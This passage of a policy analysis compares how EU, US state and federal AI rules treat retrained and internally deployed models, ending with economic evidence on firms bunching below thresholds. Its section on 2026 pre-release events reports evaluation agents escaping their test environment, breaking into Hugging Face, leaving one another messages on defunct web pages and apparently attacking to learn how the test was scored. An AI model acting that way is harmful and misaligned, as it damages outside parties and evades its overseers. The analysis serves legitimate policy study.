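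If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a legal threshold in its place. For a base model with systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. For any other general-purpose model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the 10²³ at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

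| Original model | Limit if the compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fallback is 90 times stricter for the smaller model and ten times stricter for the larger one, so modifiers have good reason to find out the original figure or make a defensible estimate. They would benefit from not knowing it only in unusual cases where the fallback is the higher limit, such as when the Commission has designated a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

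#### Totals that no single company has to report

The one-third criterion leaves a gap when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative criterion it does not become a provider. For the first company, the model's life cycle includes only its own development and work done on its behalf, so neither company clearly has to notify the Commission.

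The draft guidelines would have closed this gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office proposed adding the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to modify it, and treating the modifier as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the sum exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines omit this test. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the change was significant despite the small amount of compute. To do either, it would have to know about the model, and it may not if nobody notifies it.

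When several companies modify a model in turn, the guidelines don't specify which version is the "original". If it is the version each modifier received, eight successive modifiers can increase the total compute nearly tenfold while each adds less than a third of the compute behind that version, as in the earlier table. If it is the first developer's model, each modifier can add only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same increase takes about 27 modifiers. Neither reading adds the modifiers' compute together. The uncertainty that Orrick noted about repeated changes by a single modifier seems easier to resolve, since one company knows everything it has done.

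Splitting the work among companies under common control is less likely to succeed. Retraining that others do on the original developer's behalf is part of the original model's life cycle, so a sister company following the developer's instructions would not count as an independent modifier. The European Commission decides case by case who made a modification and considers control over the model's parameters an important factor. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, without receiving the parameters, may therefore not count as the modifier.

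#### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document its changes but not the original model, describe the data it used, and apply a copyright policy to that data. But if the base model already posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

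For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses a broader cumulative count. The narrower count may exclude generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, which is a large part of the work. A modifier could therefore exceed the one-third threshold on a broad count but stay below it on a narrow one.

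### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes the duty to reassess more specific. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code's safety chapter must update their general safety framework in response to new risks, incidents or significant changes in a model. For each model with systemic risk, they also write a Model Report that describes the model and explains why they consider its risks acceptable.

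Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, access to additional tools or more computation at the time of use. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

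The Code handles gradual retraining better than a compute limit does. It covers a model that improves greatly with little additional compute, and it compares the current model with an explanation the developer has already given. If ten small updates together invalidate that explanation, the developer must revise its Model Report. The six-month rule also limits how long changes can accumulate. But the developer decides whether a change is material, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that an update can be released immediately. These rules also do not apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold, which need no Model Report.

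The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus. The changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not affect Article 51, the compute thresholds or the treatment of retrained general-purpose models, but they postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which are products with sensitive uses such as recruitment or policing. Many of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2028. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduces a recruitment system early and improves it gradually could therefore stay outside the rules for years, unless regulators consider those improvements together.

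### What counts as "substantially modified" in American states?

California first tried to set a separate compute threshold for retraining in S.B. 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below those limits, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original model. The bill would still have made the original developer responsible for considering the harm that derivatives might cause.

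The bill set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model just above 10²⁶ FLOP, that was about 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third used in the European criterion. For a model of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have been only 3%, so the bill would have treated very large models more strictly than the European criterion does. Pistillo and Villalobos identified one weakness, which is that the bill apparently ignored fine-tuning of models below the threshold. The bill also had no express rule for adding together the compute from separate rounds of fine-tuning.

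California's current law, S.B. 53, has no separate limit for fine-tuning. A model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ in several rounds will exceed the threshold of 10²⁶. This prevents a single developer from avoiding the law by splitting its training. However, the hypothetical developer in the previous section could increase its total almost tenfold, to 8.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and still be below the threshold.

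S.B. 53 is less clear about companies that build on one another's models. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to someone else's 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model has a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but seems not to be a frontier developer, because its own share of the compute is below the threshold. California's law seems to have the same gap as the European guidelines.

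#### Criteria that the developer writes

S.B. 53 requires the developer of a model above the threshold to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The bill does not define "substantially modified," but it requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they determine whether a change is large enough. The developer therefore chooses both how large a change must be to count and which version to measure it against.

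S.B. 53 seems to let developers compare a new version of a model with either the previous release or the version in their last transparency report. Suppose that two developers both treat a 10% rise in a dangerous-capability score as substantial, but the first compares each version with the previous release and the second with the last reported version. After four successive rises of 6%, both models' scores have risen by about 26%. The first developer has published no new report, because no single rise reached 10%. The other had to publish one after two rises, which together came to about 12%.

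An advantage of leaving the criteria to developers is that they understand their models better than legislators do and can use capability tests that would go out of date if written into a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's general approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The published criteria have legal force because large developers must follow their own frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its criteria, but it must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days.

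The approach works only if the criteria are specific, because officials could verify almost nothing if a framework promised a new report whenever the company considered a change "significant". Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish any criteria, although they too must report on substantially modified models. Their reports contain mostly basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, so this gap isn't very important. Large developers must also summarise in their reports how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, and how outside evaluators were involved.

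New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' S.B. 315 take a similar approach to California's S.B. 53, which Ziosi says inspired them both. AEI describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers will probably try to use the same criteria for substantial changes in all three states. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which could make those criteria more reliable if auditors check whether the developer applied them to updates it did not report.

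The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 prices used by Heim and Koessler, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the general threshold of 10²⁶. This version shows that legislators can cover distilled models without working out how much of the teacher's compute to count. The state later agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

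### What would federal proposals require?

No federal law requires developers to submit retrained models for review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer can let the government examine an advanced model first, for at most 30 days, before other trusted partners receive it. According to the news site MeriTalk, the order expressly gives agencies no authority to make licensing or approval compulsory. Developers can therefore choose whether to offer a retrained model for testing, however large the change.

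The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory, expressly including for retrained models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying it after "substantial modifications". They would also have to describe its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could support serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

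The meaning of "substantial" would matter far more here than in California, where the result is a published report. A developer that releases an improved model every month could face a review of up to 60 days, so it would have a strong incentive to keep each update below the limit. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, so it would probably have to decide what counts as substantial and which earlier version to compare an update with. If it compared each update with the previous release, a developer could divide one large upgrade into several small ones. Comparing each update with the last version the NSA reviewed would prevent this, but a developer close to the limit might then have to wait for a review before releasing a minor change, including a safety repair.

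The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring licences, and its effect on retraining would depend on what each licence covers. If a licence covered only one version, the developer would need approval for every update, which would be unworkable for a company that releases several versions a day. If it also covered all later versions, the developer could retrain the model without limit after one approval. A workable licence would have to cover some later versions but limit how far they could change from the licensed one.

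The FRONTIER Act relies less on deciding whether a model is new. As introduced in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments. Assessments that developers repeat often enough can cover a gradually changing model without a test for what counts as a substantial modification. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could use this emergency power regardless of how the developer had made the model, but officials would need to know about the danger before they could act.

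Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has been revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Stricter state rules on substantially modified models would therefore survive. Developers would also face new disclosure and audit duties if they used AI systems to build further models largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Because these duties would depend on how a developer produces a model rather than how much compute it uses, they could cover a rapid series of small, automated updates that would each fall below a compute limit. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

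None of these bills is close to becoming law, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring expects them to push for legislation on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

### How the rules compare

| Law or proposal | Does retraining count? | Reference for measuring a change | Who decides first? | Result |
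|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: original developer | Yes, in one total from the start of pre-training | None needed | Developer; the Commission can also designate a model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, notification and continuous risk assessment |
| EU AI Act: downstream modifier | Yes, generally if it exceeds one third of the original compute | The original model; unclear for a chain of modifiers | Modifier | Duties for the change alone, or full duties if the base model has systemic risk |
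| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if it materially changes the model's capabilities | The explanation in the existing Model Report | Developer | Updated risk assessment and report before release |
| California, S.B. 53 | Yes, towards 10²⁶ FLOP | Left to the developer | Developer; large ones must publish their criteria | Transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, S.B. 315 | Probably, as in California | Probably left to the developer | Probably the developer | Transparency duties; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
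| California, S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a covered model | The covered base model | Company doing the fine-tuning | Full duties for a new covered model |
| Executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | If the developer offers the retrained model | None required | Developer | Up to 30 days of government access |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes, if the modification is substantial | Probably set by regulation | Probably the developer, under Commerce Department rules | NSA review of 30 to 60 days |
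| MONITOR Act (bill) | Depends on what a licence covers | Depends on what a licence covers | Depends on the licence terms | Licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, through ongoing assessments | None needed for ongoing assessments | Developer and auditors; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Assessments, audits and possible suspension |

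## What do exemptions for internal use leave unreviewed?

Many of the duties in these laws and bills begin when a developer releases a model. But a developer can retrain a model and use it only inside the company, for a few months or permanently. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The compute thresholds don't depend on release, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above California's threshold even if no outsider uses it. The developer's duties for such a model are much less clear while it stays inside the company.

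### How internal use differs from release

Developers usually train a public model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters and usage limits. Internally, they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that unrestricted models are more useful for research, and that companies accept the risk because the users are employees.

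Internal models can also have much wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. An internal research agent may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can change the agent's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, so they could make it cause harm, either deliberately or by writing bad instructions.

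A model that can start training runs may help build its successor. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". They argue that the public has an interest in internal models even if every released model is safe, because a company's use of its best model today affects which models it can release later, and how soon. This is a good reason for governments to want information about internal use, though it doesn't show that any particular internal model is dangerous.

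Internal models probably change more often as well. Customers who build products on a model want it to stay the same for a while, so developers tend to release distinct versions. Internally, a developer can fine-tune a model every day, connect it to other systems, or copy it into several variants that then develop separately. There are exceptions, such as Cursor, which updates its public Composer model several times a day.

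Users, journalists, academic researchers or competitors may notice when a public model misbehaves, but usually only employees can see an internal model do so, and the company decides whether to tell anyone else.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill, as of January 2026. They identified three gaps: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and regulators who lack the information they need to begin asking questions.

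Many rules assume that a company develops a product and then deploys it, so it is unclear how they apply to a model that is in development and in use at the same time. For example, a model may write code for the company while engineers use the results to improve the model. The company can call this research, and an official may have no clear legal basis for disagreeing.

To show why fixed assessment points are a problem, Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February the company fine-tunes it daily, gives it new tools and changes how staff use it. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company has disclosed nothing because it judged each change immaterial. If each day's changes raised the system's score on a test of dangerous capability by 0.5%, the score would be about 35% higher after 60 days, although no single change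 would have looked important. Their example shows that the rules permit this, but it doesn't show how often it happens, because Kwon and Casper don't measure how quickly real internal models change.

To decide whether a law applies to a model, a regulator needs to know the model's training compute, its capabilities and how the company uses it. But the regulator often cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. In practice, this is a bigger problem for identifying models than for identifying companies. Officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic train very large models, but they may not know how many unreleased models each company is using or what those models can do. Without that information, they can't ask for the right documents.

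### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Pistillo, who works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the AI Act covers internal deployment with narrow exceptions, but he calls the question open. Ansari's summary of his work suggested that it was more settled.

The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A system combines one or more models with the software, tools and permissions that let people use them. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that puts a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service. But for general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

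Pistillo addresses the gap with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies can do little with a bare model, so almost any model in serious internal use will be part of a system. On this reading, the duties for general-purpose models begin when the company puts the system into service internally, and the systemic-risk duties would also apply if the model were above the threshold.

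The strongest argument against this comes from another sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion applies even when the model is part of a system. Recitals are not binding, but supporters of coverage cannot easily dismiss the sentence on that ground, because their own argument also depends on the recital.

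Much then depends on what "essential" means. A model that answers employees' questions about holiday leave is probably not essential to any product. A model that writes most of a product's code probably is, and Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. The hard case is a model that only does research towards future models. The company could keep selling its current products without that model, so it could reasonably argue that the exclusion applies. The Commission could reply that the research is essential to the next product. If the company won, the exclusion would cover one of the uses that most concern safety researchers.

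Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would fit poorly with the Act's purpose, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on narrower and usually weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones. That result would be odd, but it may not persuade a court to disregard an express exclusion. He adds that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, although the example must presumably be consistent with the recital.

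#### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model or system is on the market or in service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) includes pre-training and post-training in this exclusion if they come before any deployment, internal or external. The exclusion would then not cover retraining a model that employees already use, at least if all its versions count as one model, as they do under the Commission's guidelines. The company could argue that each new version is still in development until staff begin to use it, but for a model that changes daily, that would exempt only a few hours at a time.

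Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but it applies only to models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model that a company intends to sell has more than one purpose, so using it for research doesn't exempt it. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, REACH. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it counts improving a production process as product-oriented research. By analogy, a small model built to study how AI systems fail would be exempt, but an internal model used to improve the next commercial one would not.

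Pistillo acknowledges that this comparison has limits. Some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and scientific research under the EU's data protection law includes technological development and privately funded work. An AI company would presumably cite that law instead of REACH.

Whether the Act applies may depend as much on where a system is used as on its purpose. If an American company's internal system is available only to staff in California, it is not in use in the EU. The Act might still apply if the system's output is used in the EU, for example if the company sends research results to colleagues in an EU office. A company that kept both the system and its output out of the EU would have a strong argument that the Act doesn't apply until it releases the system.

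Even where the Act applies, Kwon and Casper doubt that officials would learn much, because developers write the Code's detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal system, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework. But if Pistillo is right that internal use can amount to placing a model on the market, a Model Report would seem to be due as well.

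### What does "extensively internally" mean in California and New York?

S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can retrain a model heavily for its own staff without publishing a transparency report. Both do give large frontier developers some separate duties for internal use, which Kwon and Casper describe.

These developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". They also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal risk, normally every three months.

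Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the amount of work it does, how much the company relies on that work, or how long the use continues. Suppose 20 researchers use a new model to run thousands of automated agents day and night. Their company could call this limited use if it counted people, but not if it counted computation. The company is the first to decide whether its use is extensive, and it has a reason to choose the measure that lets it start sooner.

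Internal use can also grow so gradually that there is no obvious moment for the review. Ten engineers may try a model one week and a hundred may depend on it two months later, without anyone having decided to deploy it. A developer could solve this by specifying in its framework a number of users or agents that triggers the review, but the wording that Kwon and Casper quote does not require one.

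The quarterly summaries partly close the information gap, because companies have to send them even if officials haven't requested them and the model hasn't been released. A company can keep changing a model for up to three months before it has to report again, which is a long time for a model that changes daily. The main weakness is that officials receive only a summary, without the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism in either law for checking the company's account.

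New York does more than California to find out which companies it should supervise. Large frontier developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, but they don't have to list their internal models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

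California's law protects whistleblowers among employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for their concerns. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent in the RAISE Act. Such protections matter more for internal models than for released ones because employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

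### Federal bills on internal use

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, developers of advanced systems would have to take part and supply code, training data and model parameters on request. They could not deploy a system until they had complied. The programme would also collect information on incidents such as loss of control and scheming, in which a model deceives the people supervising it.

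Both kinds of incident can occur before release, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company using a 10²⁶ FLOP model only for its own research would arguably have to join the programme. If it did not join, the ban on deployment would have no effect, because the company would not be deploying the model. The Energy Department could ask for the model's code and parameters, but only if it knew the model existed.

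The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off a powerful system after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that are offered to third parties and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

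The bill would therefore not cover a purely internal model, however expensive or dangerous it was. The revenue test could also exempt newly released models for a time, since they have no sales from the previous year. That would depend on whether officials treated a retrained version as a new system. If they did, a company that regularly replaced its main model could repeatedly reset its counted sales to zero.

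The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly of the three. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, so a developer could no longer delay testing by postponing release. But the rule would need a workable definition of when internal deployment begins. Like a licence under the MONITOR Act, it would also have to specify how much a model could change before it needed a new test.

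| Proposal | What would apply to a purely internal model? |
|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Arguably a duty to supply information on request, but the ban on deployment would not apply |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because the system is not on offer to third parties |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing before internal deployment |
| American AI Security Act and MONITOR Act | Apparently nothing until release |

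Other proposals treat internal use in very different ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers' published frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, much as the state laws do. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but no other department or agency could suspend internal use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

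Two stricter proposals would make it matter less whether a model is used internally or released. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published an *AI Threat Prevention Act* in December 2026 that would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the department would then monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle.

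### What happened before release in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. Agents built on the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. At least one of the models was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast. The agents left one another messages on defunct web pages and old wikis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored.

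The timeline of the attack on Hugging Face supports Kwon and Casper's point about information. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might have learned much less about the attack, and learned it later.

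Few duties clearly applied to the models before release. No federal law required OpenAI to have them reviewed, and the RAISE Act was not due to take effect until January 2027. S.B. 53 was in force, so OpenAI's safety framework had to address risks from internal use. But a company could argue that a cyber evaluation counts as testing, not "extensive" internal use. California's 15-day reporting rule may not have applied, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident focuses largely on death, injury and catastrophic harm.

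Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act probably excluded the evaluation of models that were not yet on the market or in service. Signatories to the Code of Practice must report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout the life cycle of any model already subject to the Code. OpenAI could therefore have had different duties for two models that were involved in the same attack.

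Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies only to systems offered to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave). Even if the attack stopped being part of a structured test once it reached another company's servers, as one could argue, the bill would still not cover a model that was never offered to third parties.

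The breach is better evidence about weak containment than about internal deployment in the strict sense, because the agents were taking a test rather than doing the company's work. A review before the test might not have prevented the breach, since a reviewer who wanted to know how well the models could attack computers would have needed a similar test. Stronger isolation of the test environment would have been more useful. Still, the attack undermines the assumption that a model can't harm outsiders until the developer releases it.

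OpenAI had earlier paused a long-horizon model (one meant to work on long tasks with little supervision) that it had already deployed internally. This is closer to what the internal-use rules address. Under California's approach, the company would assess the risks itself and would not need an official's permission to start using such a model or to resume after a pause. These rules allow a careful developer to stop quickly, but so far they give the public little assurance that a less careful one would.

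### Why researchers need some unreviewed experiments

The best argument for an exemption is that safety research often requires models that would fail a safety review. Researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. In some of the experiments that Pistillo cites, researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and checked whether safety training removed it. In another, they gave a model a secret objective to see whether auditors could discover it. A rule that allowed only models with acceptable behaviour to run would prevent this work.

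Many such experiments would not need an exemption for internal use, because their models are far below any compute threshold. OpenAI, for instance, has trained small models similar to GPT-2, a model from 2019, to study how models compute their answers. But some faults may appear only in the largest models, and researchers need to experiment above the threshold to study them. They also need helpful-only versions to find out what a model could do for a malicious user if its safeguards failed.

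Safety research and commercial work are often hard to separate. Pistillo classes reinforcement learning that repairs weaknesses in current AI systems as product-oriented research, which would not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6). But requiring outside approval for each attempted repair would keep the faulty version in use for longer.

Limited internal use can also reveal problems before a model reaches the public. A few dozen trained employees, with logs and a way to stop the model, are a safer first group of users than millions of customers. If a full review were required before internal use, it would take place when the developer knew least about the model.

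Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models confidential. Outside reviewers may see trade secrets, and every extra copy of a model's parameters is another target for thieves. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns but note that other high-risk industries have given regulators confidential access. They also warn that competition encourages companies to deploy internal models quickly and skimp on security, so confidentiality alone doesn't protect a model from theft.

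These arguments justify exempting contained experiments more than models a company uses in its ordinary work, but the same model can be used for both. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on factors such as whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A developer could then test a faulty model in isolation without a review, but would need one before letting the model change production code. Officials would still depend on the company to report those facts accurately. Kwon and Casper also mention an alternative, a threshold based on the total computation spent running a model internally. This would be easier to verify, but it could exempt a dangerous model that runs briefly and cover a harmless one that runs all year.

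## Is there evidence that firms arrange themselves around thresholds?

The gaps described so far show how a developer could avoid review, but not whether developers do. Economists have studied the same question for much longer in taxation, employment law and merger control. In all three fields, unusually many firms or deals fall just below the legal threshold, at least in the figures companies report. In AI, there is a clear case involving chips, but the evidence about models is mostly disputes over how companies label and interpret their own releases.

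### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms just below a threshold. To measure it, researchers must estimate how many firms would be there without the threshold. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues did this for UK value-added tax (VAT) in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*. A British business must register for VAT once its annual turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 to £81,000 over the years they studied, 2004/05 to 2014/15.

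A registered business must charge VAT on all its taxable sales, not only those above the threshold, so exceeding it even slightly can be expensive. Suppose a hairdresser takes £82,000 a year and can't raise her prices. At a VAT rate of 20%, she would owe about £13,700, less any VAT she paid on her supplies.

The researchers took 3.46 million annual records from 968,353 companies and sorted them into bands of £1,000 by their distance from the threshold. They set aside the bands that the threshold might affect, from £14,000 below it to £24,000 above, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve gave the expected number of companies in each of the missing bands. They then calculated:

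bunching = (actual − expected companies, added up over the affected bands below the threshold) ÷ (average expected number per band)

The result was 1.361, with a standard error of 0.202. If the curve predicts 10,000 companies per band, there are about 13,600 more companies just below the threshold than expected. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between about 1.0 and 1.8. The method assumes that turnover would be smoothly distributed without the threshold, which is reasonable with so many companies.

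On average, 43% of companies below the VAT threshold had registered voluntarily. Registration lets a business reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and registered customers can reclaim the VAT it charges them. Liu and colleagues found that, among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, bunching was about 0.5 where sales to final consumers were least common and 1.4 where they were most common. The response to the threshold therefore depends on who ends up paying the tax. An AI developer whose corporate customers wanted proof of safety testing might likewise accept a review that the law didn't require.

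The study cannot distinguish companies that limited their sales from companies that under-reported them, though it found some signs of under-reporting. It also can't detect businesses that split into several small companies, a practice that separate VAT rules address.

### When firms only report being small

Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, including duties to set up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer with 50 employees than with 49.

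Without such rules, the number of firms normally falls with size along a curve called a power law. The French data had a bulge just below 50 employees, a dip just above it, and fewer large firms than the curve for small firms predicted. Using an economic model, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules cost firms above the threshold as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. More than half of the larger estimate therefore depends on how French wages adjust rather than on the bunching.

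Later research casts doubt on whether firms were staying small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the workforce firms declared in their tax returns with payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate. When they recalculated each firm's workforce from the payroll data, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

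Honest mistakes could explain some of the difference, since only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the right number at any size. But the share that under-reported jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms also became more likely to leave out exactly enough employees to declare 49 (one for firms with 50, two for firms with 51, and so on), which ordinary errors would not produce.

Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid the rules. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce did. Firms faced no direct penalty for putting a wrong number on the tax form, and that number was often the only one a trade union could look up. Firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as others. If firms did avoid the rules this way, the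 threshold did less damage to growth than the earlier study suggests, and the rules protected fewer workers than the law intended.

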